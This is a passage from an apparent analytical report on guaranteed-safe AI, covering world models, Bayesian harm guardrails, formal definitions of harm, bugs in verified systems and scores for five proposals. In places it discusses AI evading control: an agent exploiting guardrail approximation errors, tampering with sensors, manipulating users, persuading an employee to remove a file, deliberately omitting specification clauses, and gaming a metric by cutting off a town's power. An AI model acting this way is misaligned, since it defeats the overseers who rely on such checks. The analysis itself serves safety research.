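The example certificate for the random walk shows how sensitive a bound can be to errors in the model. It proved a risk of at most 1/1024 from 10 steps below the danger line, assuming an upward probability of 1/3. If the true upward probability is 0.4, the risk is about 1.7%, roughly 18 times the certified bound.

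Let r be the chance that the quantity ever gets one step above where it is now. It may go up at once, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it goes down, with probability 0.6, and must then climb two steps, which has a chance of r². So

r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the right one because the quantity drifts downwards. The quantity must climb ten steps to reach the danger line, so the risk is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 per cent. That is about 18 times the proved bound, although the proof contains no mistake. With an upward probability of 0.45 the risk is 13 per cent, and at 0.5 the quantity is certain to reach the line eventually.

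A monitor that checked only the odds would usually raise the alarm too late. It would need roughly 200 ticks to tell 0.4 from 1/3 by counting upward steps, but the runs that end in disaster are unusually fast and reach the danger line after 50 ticks on average. A better monitor would watch the quantity itself and switch to a backup controller when it comes within, say, three steps of the line. That works if the backup can reliably bring the quantity down from there, which is another claim about the world, though a simpler one.

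### Models that people write or audit

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked. Level 0 is no model at all, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it assigns enough probability to models they already trust. At level 3, human experts fully audit the models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so the verifier needs no model.

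Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars, and scientists do so for epidemics and particle physics. The great advantage of writing a model by hand is that the expert knows what it assumes and where it stops applying. The approach fails for economies, ecosystems and people, where nobody can write down enough of what matters. It also depends on how much science there is to write down. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, imagines building a world model from what he remembers of ninth-grade biology, which would produce only very small guarantees.

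Building models up from physics avoids some of this, since the known laws are extremely accurate for everyday matter. But it takes an immense amount of computation, and a modeller can't learn from those laws alone what is in a particular patient's cells at a given time.

AI could write much of the model. A language model can turn a description of a system into a probabilistic program, which is code that simulates the system, including its uncertainties, and experts can then read the code. ARIA's original 2024 plan divides this work into tasks that sound quite manageable. AI would pull physical parameters out of spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extract equations from scientific papers, suggest fixes for inconsistent data and discuss each component with human experts, much as programmers review each other's code. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main challenge to be predictive accuracy.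 Auditing also has a weakness, because an expert who reads a model of a power grid will probably spot a wrong number but may not notice that the model leaves out squirrels, which can cause outages.

AI's technical skill has grown faster than ARIA expected. Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18m, originally meant for fine-tuning AI systems, into tools for AI agents and people. As evidence of the pace, her 2026 plan cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Estimates of how long human engineers would take ranged from 2 to 17 weeks.

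MirrorCode is a coding test, but it is relevant to modelling because a faithful copy of a program is also a model of that program. Anyone can check the copy by running both versions on as many inputs as they like, including very strange ones. A model of a power grid can't be tested this freely, because operators won't cause a blackout to check a prediction. The result therefore supports proposal A, which verifies software and hardware, much more than proposal B, the gatekeeper for one physical system.

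### Learning many models at once

The guardrail in proposal D uses Bayes' rule to weight its theories of the world. Each theory starts with a prior weight. Its weight after some data is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability the theory gave to that data, so theories that predicted well gain weight while the others lose it.

It is hard to decide which theories the guardrail should use. If it averages all their predictions, a majority of wrong theories can outweigh the true one. If it follows the most alarming theory regardless of weight, it will never allow anything. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a rule in between. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any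 of the kept theories predicts. The true chance is no higher than this as long as the true theory is among those kept.

The argument that the true theory will stay in the set uses the same mathematics as the certificate for the random walk. Let W be 1 divided by the weight of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, W does not grow on average as they arrive. W is also never negative, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1/100. This means that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the weight of the true theory never falls below a hundredth of its prior, and setting α just below that level keeps the theory in the set however long the system runs. The observations don't have to be independent, and conditions may change as the agent acts.

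If the data points are independent and come from an unchanging source, the paper has a simpler result that needs no α. It uses the theory whose weight times predicted chance of harm is highest. After enough data, that theory's prediction is a safe ceiling on the chance of harm, but the theorem doesn't show how much data is enough.

Under the more general result, the prior determines how many far-fetched theories the guardrail must consider, any of which can block an action. If the true theory started with a weight of 1/1,000, α must be below 1/100,000, which already lets in some very far-fetched theories. A realistic theory of the world would start with a much lower weight. Under one common kind of prior, every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight, so a true theory 1,000 bits long starts at 2^(−1000). With α below that, the guardrail would have to consider practically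 every theory. The paper lists this as an open problem and suggests looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

Its experiment shows the trade-off on a small scale. An agent plays a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible lists. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, so pursuing reward conflicts directly with staying safe. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of explosion is too high. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each setting.

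With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but rarely earned anything. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. In between, it did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes slightly better or worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true list failed when its limit was too high. If every pull has a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 93 per cent. All these results came from a test in which the true theory was guaranteed to be among those considered and a computer could update every weight directly.

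More data can't resolve some uncertainties. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur and another predicts when the sensors will record harm. While the sensors work, the two make identical predictions, so observations can't favour the right one. Their predictions differ only when somebody tampers with the sensors. A guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories, and if it counts tampering as a harm, it can try to block the first attempt. This approach is elegant, but it again depends on a very small α.

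In the error budget, δ for proposal D includes the chance that the guardrail has discarded the true theory and the chance that it never included it among its candidates. The mathematics bounds only the first. In practice, a neural network would also have to approximate the theories' weights, and the agent under supervision might learn to exploit the approximation errors.

### Models that err on the side of caution

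Ammann's main answer to critics is that a model can be accurate without being exact. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), she gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45.

A cautious model of the random walk allows any upward probability up to 0.4. The score V = (2/3)^(distance to danger) then works as a certificate because a step up multiplies it by 3/2, a step down multiplies it by 2/3, and the expected multiplier at the worst odds is 0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1. The proved bound rises from 0.001 to 0.017, but it is now true. An operator who still wants a bound of 0.001 has to start 18 steps below the danger line instead of 10. Caution would similarly require real operators to keep spare capacity, run machines more slowly or forgo useful actions that the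 gatekeeper refuses.

Caution is practical when a simple abstraction captures most of what matters. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber meeting the ball, which the engineers handled by adding three springs to the model. The robot was good enough to beat most human players. As she admits, though, the model has no certified limit on its error, and a table-tennis robot can lose some matches and still be a success.

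The most ambitious example is predicting whether a new virus is dangerous. Critics say this would require simulating a whole human body, but Ammann replies that a cautious check needs far less. The check tests every protein that the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the pair could let the virus into a cell. Each test models a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. As cautious checks usually do, this one would also reject some useful things, in this case some helpful gene therapies. It covers only infection of human cells, so it would miss toxins that kill without entering a cell and crop diseases that cause famine. Ammann considers the full scheme too hard for present capabilities.

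### One language for switches, weather and strangers

A single power grid contains several kinds of behaviour. A circuit breaker is open or closed, voltage varies continuously, and the wind is random, with odds that forecasters can estimate. A neighbouring operator's decisions may have no known odds. Engineers have good notations for each kind, such as differential equations for voltage, but few that combine them. A proof about the whole grid must cover every kind together, so ARIA is looking for a common mathematical language.

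A verifier should average over random behaviour and assume the worst about unknown behaviour. The invented example below gives the chance that a power line overloads.

| | Windy (90% of days) | Calm (10% of days) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour exports power | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Neighbour does not export | 0.002 | 0.004 |

If the neighbour always exports, the average risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.0029. If it never does, the risk is 0.0022. But 0.0029 is not a safe ceiling if the neighbour can see the weather, because it might export only on calm days, which would raise the risk to 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.0038. The right ceiling therefore depends on what each party knows when it acts. If the modelling language didn't specify this, two engineers could combine correct models and get a wrong bound.

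ARIA's theorists are using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Circuit diagrams, program structures and many other modelling notations all count as diagrams in category theory, so the same rules for joining diagrams could apply to all of them. In its original plan, ARIA also hoped to connect whole domains, so that a model of an epidemic could pass the effect of a lockdown on to a model of electricity demand. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most databases.

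Such a language would make models easier to build, combine and audit, but it would not make them true. ARIA therefore plans to choose applications in domains that science already understands, where people can take the necessary measurements and small differences in starting conditions don't lead to very different outcomes.

### The case against, and the replies

The oldest objection is that proofs cannot establish anything about real machines. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that an algorithm is a logical structure that can be verified by deduction, while a program is a causal model of that structure running on physical hardware. He concluded that proof could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, has little patience with this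 argument, but in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) he accepts that every proof rests on assumptions, such as that nobody can break the encryption, and that somebody has to deal with each of them somehow.

Fetzer was right that nobody can prove a physical system safe with complete certainty, because the δ in the error budget is never provably zero. But verification can still help a great deal if software faults cause most of a system's failures, because it can remove those faults even if the chips can still overheat.

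Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises more practical objections. He notes that engineers used formal methods on the computer that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved only that the computer's design was free of certain errors, and nothing about the landing. He thinks that serious AI threats involve too much biology and human behaviour to model, that nobody could collect the data needed to start building such a model, and that AI will be able to fill the gaps only when it is already too dangerous. He also asks how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

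He argues in part against the idea that proofs could bring the failure rate of deployed systems down to zero. Martinez Suñe calls this criticism unfair to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where the specification can include a probability of harm. That is a good defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but a weaker one of Tegmark and Omohundro, who put much more weight on what is provably impossible.

The two sides have argued in most detail about DNA synthesis. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answers, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that the machine would not have to judge safety. A biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would refuse all others. This removes nearly all the biology from the machine's world model, and it looks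 feasible. But it is a much smaller claim than the one in *Provably safe systems*, where the design software itself had to prove that a virus was safe for humans. The list would also be of little use to a laboratory that wants to make a new sequence.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Ammann and her co-authors reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can criticise them. This is fair as a comparison with other approaches, but explicit assumptions can still be false, and the guarantee may then fail.

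Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a world model has to cover every route an attack could take, not just the one an attacker has to predict well. Some attacks hardly need prediction; an arsonist, for example, can start a fire without knowing which way it will spread.

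Of the replies, run-time monitoring does most to reduce δ. The error budget suggests that monitoring is useful even alongside a proof, because the proof limits ε and the monitor limits the damage when the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really believes they have a guarantee. Ammann points out that with a backup controller standing by, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover, rather than that the main controller will be safe forever. This greatly shortens the period over which the model must be right. Monitoring suits systems with a safe state to return to and enough warning to get there, such as a grid with spare capacity. It offers little protection against a released virus or a leaked secret.

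People are even harder to model. One commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anybody could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann doesn't claim to have one, and she considers guaranteed-safe AI a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individuals do. She does propose a way to contain an AI that might manipulate its users. If the verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, so it has only one bit of information with which to influence anyone. This is ingenious, but a request for a business plan, for example, rarely has only one correct answer.

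Modelling the environment also takes a lot of labour. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people write it down as logical statements. Its staff wrote millions of statements over decades, but Cyc never acquired the general common sense that Lenat wanted. ARIA's original plan quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's advice to build in methods for discovering the world's complexity instead of the complexity itself, and leaves most of the writing to AI. That probably solves the labour problem. But nobody could tell how much Cyc was still missing either, and writing faster wouldn't solve that.

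On The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber describes an "oil spot" strategy of modelling the environment in stages, starting with power systems and software, where good models are possible, and expanding as the tools improve. Ammann adds that each model should include some uncertainty at its boundaries with the parts of the world it leaves out. The strategy makes sense for the first areas, but errors can accumulate as the models are connected. If ten connected models each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be up to 10 per cent, before counting any effects that appear only when the systems interact.

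The replies therefore answer Fetzer's objection, and they answer Dickson's for systems with clear boundaries, good measurements and a safe state to fall back on. Dickson's doubts mostly stand for open-ended biology and human behaviour, and Ammann partly concedes the point.

### Scores for the five proposals

| Proposal | Score for modelling the environment |
|---|---|
| A. Verified software and hardware | 3 |
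| B. Gatekeeper for one physical system | 2 |
| C. Provably compliant hardware and software | 1 |
| D. Learned model that bounds harm | 1 |
| E. General agent in the open world | 0 |

A scores highest because people built most of its environment and can specify what goes in and out. Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS programme, where verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A scores below 4 because the models usually leave out some physical effects, such as secrets leaking through a chip's power use, and assume the encryption is secure.

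B gets a 2. Grid operators use models every day that predict normal behaviour well, but they have no trustworthy limit on how wrong those models can be in unusual conditions, when a gatekeeper would matter most. Monitoring and a backup controller make such errors less dangerous but don't provide that limit.

The chips in C would deserve a 2 on their own. Omohundro acknowledges that proving hardware secure against physical attack requires device models and proofs beyond today's common practice. The full proposal scores 1 because it also covers laboratories, drones and aircraft, whose surroundings are much harder to describe, and a list of permitted sequences helps with only one of these.

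D has a sound theorem and a toy example that works. Nobody has shown that a large learned model contains an accurate enough theory of the situations in which an agent might act, or how far the model's probabilities could be wrong. D scores 1 instead of 0 because a guardrail for a limited set of actions, such as installing software patches, would only need to learn a fairly short list of effects.

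E scores 0. Its world model would have to include everything relevant that a general agent might affect, and nobody can yet list all of those things for an agent that designs climate interventions.

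## Can safety be written down as a property to prove?

A proof that a self-driving car never drives into anything also holds for a car that stops dead in the fast lane, where a lorry hits it. In the error budget, that collision counts towards γ, the chance of harm that the specification permits. Reducing γ requires a better statement of what people want, not a stronger proof or a better world model.

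### Five specifications, from easy to hard

How hard that is depends on the property. The five below get steadily harder, even if the world model contains everything they mention.

The easiest is that a program makes no memory errors, which are behind many security holes. Written out, it requires that

for every input and every step, the program uses only memory that it has reserved and not yet released

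The rules of the programming language define every term in the property, so engineers who disagree about a term can look it up. The property also guarantees little, since a program can satisfy it and still get every bank balance wrong.

Next comes the rule that only authorised devices can connect to a network. The call for proposals from Ammann's programme sketches this specification for WireGuard, a system for encrypted private networks. In symbols,

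reach(d, r, t) ⇒ authenticated(d, t) and allowed(d, r, t)

The property to prove is that if device d can reach resource r at time t, then d has proved its identity and the access policy allows the connection. The team must also prove that this stays true whenever somebody enrols a device, changes its keys or removes it. The terms are clear, but the proof depends on things it doesn't check. The sketch assumes that identities are issued correctly, and a manager may have written a careless policy. The rule would also let in a thief with an unlocked laptop, because the laptop is an authorised device. Finally, the rule restricts access but doesn't require it, so a network that never connects anybody satisfies it.

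The third specification is for a power grid:

P(frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz all day) ≥ 0.9999

A safety specification for a power grid can require the controller to keep the frequency within a set band on all but about one day in 27 years. This requirement is clear and engineers can measure frequency, though the numbers are a matter of choice. But the requirement is incomplete, because when power is short, a controller can hold the frequency steady by cutting off a town. The specification therefore also needs a limit on lost supply, and somebody has to decide whether an hour without power counts the same for a hospital and a car park.

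Ammann's plan gives a more general form, which limits how much an action may add to the risk of harm:

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ x

Here the terms have no agreed definitions. "Harm" has no unit or time limit, and "doing nothing" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the chance of a blackout tomorrow is 0.5 per cent if an AI runs the grid, 0.4 per cent if the present operators do, and 3 per cent if everybody leaves the controls alone. The AI then raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points or lowers it by 2.5, depending on which alternative counts as doing nothing. Limiting the risk from each action also doesn't limit the total, since a thousand actions that each add 0.01 percentage points could together add 10.

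The hardest specification is the one most people would think of first:

for every person p and every action a, a does not harm p

Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree in edge cases about whether somebody was harmed. The specification also drops the allowance x, which means that any harm violates it. An AI that dispatches ambulances for a large city will eventually send one that hits somebody, so no useful dispatcher could meet the specification.

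Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything that humans might want in every context). Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the first three above, are at level 3. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks decide what some of its words refer to. A network can learn to classify "harm" from examples, even though nobody can define the word. The proof then shows only that the system avoids whatever the network classes as harm, and a strong planner may find harmful actions that the network classes as safe.

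### Two attempts to define harm

Researchers have tried to define harm exactly. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how they affect one another. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned. There is also a default utility, which is roughly what that person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

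- the outcome's utility is below the default;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not really have turned out worse.

The definition handles a case that simpler ones get wrong. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so comparing outcomes with and without the heart attack shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues also remove the heart attack, but they can hold other facts as they actually were, including the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Batman then lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The same problem arises in a military example. A drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it, and most people would want a definition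 under which the drone harmed the refugees.

The same step causes trouble in an example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022). A soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives. By this definition, then, the officer harmed him, although no choice open to the officer could have saved him. Richens and colleagues think this verdict is plainly wrong.

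They prefer to choose a default action and compare outcomes:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

If the default is a rescue, the soldier dies either way and the officer did no harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient, but the formula gives zero harm if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the sensible default there is no treatment. When one robber strikes just before another would have, they ignore the first robber's effect on the second, so the person building the model must also choose which effects to ignore.

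The formula does expose a weakness in the do-nothing specification. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients would die untreated. Drug A saves 100 of them and kills nobody, while drug B saves 150 but kills 50 others who would have recovered. With either drug 400 patients die, so both lower the chance of death by 10 percentage points, and a specification about that chance can't distinguish them. If death has utility 0 and survival 1, the formula gives a harm of 0 for drug A and 0.05 for drug B, because lives saved do not cancel lives lost. But nobody can observe which patients would have recovered untreated, so the harm figure has to come from the causal model.

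Even when people agree on the facts, they may build different models. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car has eight seconds before it hits a stationary vehicle, and its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures Bob, the driver. The manufacturer's model contains two options, the fence and a worse crash, so the car harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob's model has a third option, alerting him at once, and he is sure he would have steered clear, so under his model the harm is strict. The definition makes it clear where they disagree but cannot settle the disagreement, and its authors don't intend it to.

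Both definitions therefore depend on a default that somebody has to supply. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed if the default includes a tip, as it might in the United States, but not if it doesn't, as in much of Europe. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, measures the size of a harm but still needs a default, and its tipping example uses the customary 20 per cent. Before any accident happens, a verifier needs a default for every person the system might affect, whereas a court can argue about the default afterwards.

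Checking for harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition also quickly becomes infeasible as models grow, because it requires searching through alternative actions and combinations of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant models to be small. Richens and colleagues answer that even their own simple model of drug doses is too big, because a dose can take any value in a range.

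### What went wrong in verified systems

Engineers have more experience with technical specifications, and that experience is fairly encouraging. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the code of three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and tested them. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs.

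| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible software libraries, the tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once |

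None of the bugs was in the protocols, the intricate rules that keep the computers in agreement, although the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs evidently worked for the part of the system they covered.

A system that meets IronFleet's specification may carry out the same request twice if the network delivers the message twice, as networks sometimes do. This gap is easy to miss, and it hardly matters for a request to read a file, but it does matter for a payment. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, also lists the opposite mistake, a specification that demands too much.

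The 11 bugs in the linking code came from false assumptions about the verified program's surroundings, which in guaranteed-safe AI belong to the world model. These and the two specification bugs make up 13 of the 16, so the study supports the common view that modelling the world and stating what is safe are the weak parts, though the evidence is much stronger for modelling. The sample is small, and all three systems were prototypes whose specifications used terms with agreed definitions and did not require anyone to define harm.

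Missile defence was a far harder case. In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Two years later the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on the computing this would need. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained why he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for it.

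The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but its developers could not know what either would look like, and the enemy could change some of their features on the day of battle. They also could not predict how many targets the software would have to follow at once, or which of its own computers and communication links would survive. They could not name a worst case to design for. Nobody could test the software realistically before a war, and the war would be too short to fix bugs during it.

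In one sense missile defence had a clear specification, since everyone agrees that no warhead should land. But the engineers had no way to turn that goal into software requirements, because the requirements depended on an opponent's choices. Most of this problem therefore counts against the environment score, though some of it belongs here, because people can agree on a goal without agreeing on the requirements that would achieve it.

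Parnas had seen software cope well with failing components only when the likely failures were predictable from experience, rare and independent of each other, and when the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting damage. A well-run grid meets some of these conditions on an ordinary day. An agent in the open world can count on none of them, especially if a capable adversary is looking for gaps.

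### Ways to get better specifications

The most reliable remedy is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials, or that AI chips work only in a fixed area. They also recommend specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to define. For example, engineers can require that a car not collide with a pedestrian, even though nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

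Narrow properties leave a lot out. The cybersecurity call from Ammann's programme covers only attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer. It excludes tricking staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks from the hardware, which the programme expects defenders to handle in other ways. The programme estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect specifications and proofs for all the world's software would leave well over half of that cost.

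Another remedy is to use several specifications and allow only actions that satisfy them all. Suppose each of five specifications has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular harm. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. If one AI model drafted all five from the same instructions, the chance could be close to 20 per cent. Requiring all five also means refusing more useful actions. If each specification wrongly blocks 5 per cent of them, the five together could block up to 25 per cent.

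Specifications may also conflict, as when a car can avoid hitting a child only by crossing a solid white line. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a rulebook that ranks the rules so that the more important one takes precedence, but someone still has to decide the ranking.

That somebody should arguably be the people affected. Ammann's plan includes research on how groups can deliberate over acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. But a group's preferences may not add up to any ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century. Say three neighbourhoods vote on what to protect first in a power shortage:

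| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Homes | Factories | Trains |
| East | Factories | Trains | Homes |
| South | Trains | Homes | Factories |

Two of the three prefer homes to factories, two prefer factories to trains, and two prefer trains to homes, so majority voting gives the controller no consistent order to follow. Any rule for resolving this favours somebody, so a fair process can make the specification legitimate even if not everyone agrees with it.

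Learning preferences from behaviour avoids the meetings, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data cannot determine what a person wants, even with unlimited data. A commuter who always takes the slow road may love the view or fear the motorway, and these motives require different specifications if a warehouse later blocks the view.

Direct questions work better when people can recognise the right answer. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a survey by a Microsoft researcher, describes TiCoder, a system that asks programmers about ambiguous cases. If the task is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A programmer who answers no has settled that the result should contain no repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to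 84 per cent, though the sample was small and the tasks were short. The right answer is harder to recognise when a resident is asked whether cheaper electricity is worth a slightly higher chance of blackouts.

### Specifications drafted by AI

AI could do most of the drafting of specifications while people check the result. There is demand for such help. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) names two overwhelming obstacles to AI-written software: the difficulty of specifying goals and the tendency of AI models to make things up. The Computing Community Consortium's *Beyond Code Engineering Trustworthy Software Systems with AI at Scale* (2026) calls for new ways to capture what users intend.

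In one test described by Lahiri, language models read ordinary descriptions of functions in large Java projects and wrote conditions that the functions' results should satisfy. Those conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs, including some that an established tool had missed. That is useful for finding bugs but falls far short of a guarantee, since the buggy code satisfied the conditions in the other seven cases out of eight.

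People are poor at spotting such gaps. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, and expert reviewers labelled it strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. As with the network that connects nobody, a useless program would have passed, in this case one that always returned an empty list. The repair was to require that an element be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

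An automated check had found the gap. It uses two tests, neither of which needs a finished program:

- The specification should accept the right answer in every example.
- It should reject that answer after somebody has changed it into a wrong one.

The lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] have the common elements [2, 3]. Four wrong answers are [2, 3, 4], [2, 2, 3], [2] and the empty list. The original specification rejects the first two and accepts the last two, so it scores 2 out of 4. The repaired one rejects all four and scores 4. Across the whole evaluation, the automated checks found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two with copying errors. But the method depends on the quality of its examples, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. Lahiri's central point is that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct.

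AI is much better at writing formal specifications when people have already described in detail what they want. The 3DGen system turned the official descriptions of 20 network data formats into formal specifications, from which another tool generated provably correct code for reading those formats. Most of these measurements come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do considerably better, though greater skill helps less when users have not decided what they want.

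A small proof checker removes the need to trust whoever found a proof. We still have to trust whoever wrote the specification, however skilled they are, because a proof that a system meets a worthless specification can still be valid.

An AI drafter could leave out a clause, by mistake or on purpose, and the reviewers who missed the empty list might well miss that too. Ammann accepts that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is. Having a different developer's model criticise the draft should help, unless the two models share the same weaknesses.

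The last remedy is to search deliberately for harmful behaviour that satisfies the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can concentrate on those. People reviewing such cases would have caught the empty list at once. Fonseca and colleagues built a kit for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code. It can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, though they designed it after finding them. Ammann's programme pays for a red team and requires teams to publish their specifications. This lets outsiders search as well, including those who will keep what they find to themselves.

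Searching a specification for gaps and finding none proves little by itself, so the specification still has the weakness of testing that guaranteed-safe AI was meant to overcome. But a short specification is much easier to search than a neural network, and once someone fixes a gap, it stays fixed for every system that uses the specification.

### Would narrow specifications be enough for advanced AI?

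Those who think safety can be written down this way can argue that preventing the worst harms doesn't require a definition of harm. An AI system acts on the world through computers, laboratories and machines, and each of these can have a simple rule. For example, a rule that a chip must stop working outside its permitted area doesn't depend on a theory of human welfare. Dalrymple and colleagues expect services built for one task to need only a definition of safety that suits that task. They also point out that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise what people want at some stage, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs.

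Part of the case against comes from the same paper. A measure that tracks safety in normal use can stop tracking it once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). For example, a system might cut off a town to keep the grid's frequency steady. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning, which is also when a narrow specification seems most likely to fail. An AI confined to a verified network might also persuade an employee to carry a file out of the building, which no rule about network connections covers. Dickson's doubts about modelling people apply to any rule that would cover it. Other approaches share this difficulty, but most of them don't offer a numerical bound on harm.

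Much of the disagreement is about what advanced AI will be allowed to do. If a gatekeeper lets a system choose only among settings for a grid, a few narrow properties can cover most of what could go wrong, however clever the system is. If the system can send emails, hire people and write software, each new ability creates ways to cause harm that the existing properties don't cover. Narrow specifications would still make some disasters less likely, but nobody could combine them into a bound on the total risk. They are probably enough for proposals A and B, but they are not enough for E, and companies have strong commercial reasons to want something like E.

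### Scores for the five proposals

| Proposal | Score for stating safety |
|---|---|
| A. Verified software and hardware | 3 |
| B. Gatekeeper for one physical system | 2 |
| C. Provably compliant hardware and software | 2 |
| D. Learned model that bounds harm | 1 |
| E. General agent in the open world | 0 |

A scores 3 because engineers agree on what memory safety and access control mean, and they can state the full behaviour of many components. It doesn't score 4 because even careful teams have left gaps in their specifications, as with IronFleet, and because old software often has no reliable record of its intended behaviour.

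B gets a 2. Frequency limits and similar properties are clearly defined and cover important harms, but experts can easily name harms they miss, such as an unfair choice of whose power to cut. A grid operator with a regulator and established rules could probably reach a 3 by writing those choices down.

C also scores 2, one point more than for modelling its environment. Rules about where a chip may run or when a program expires are easy to state, though it can be hard to prove that a physical device obeys them. The proposal's larger promises require formal definitions of phrases such as "safe for humans", and nobody has supplied them.

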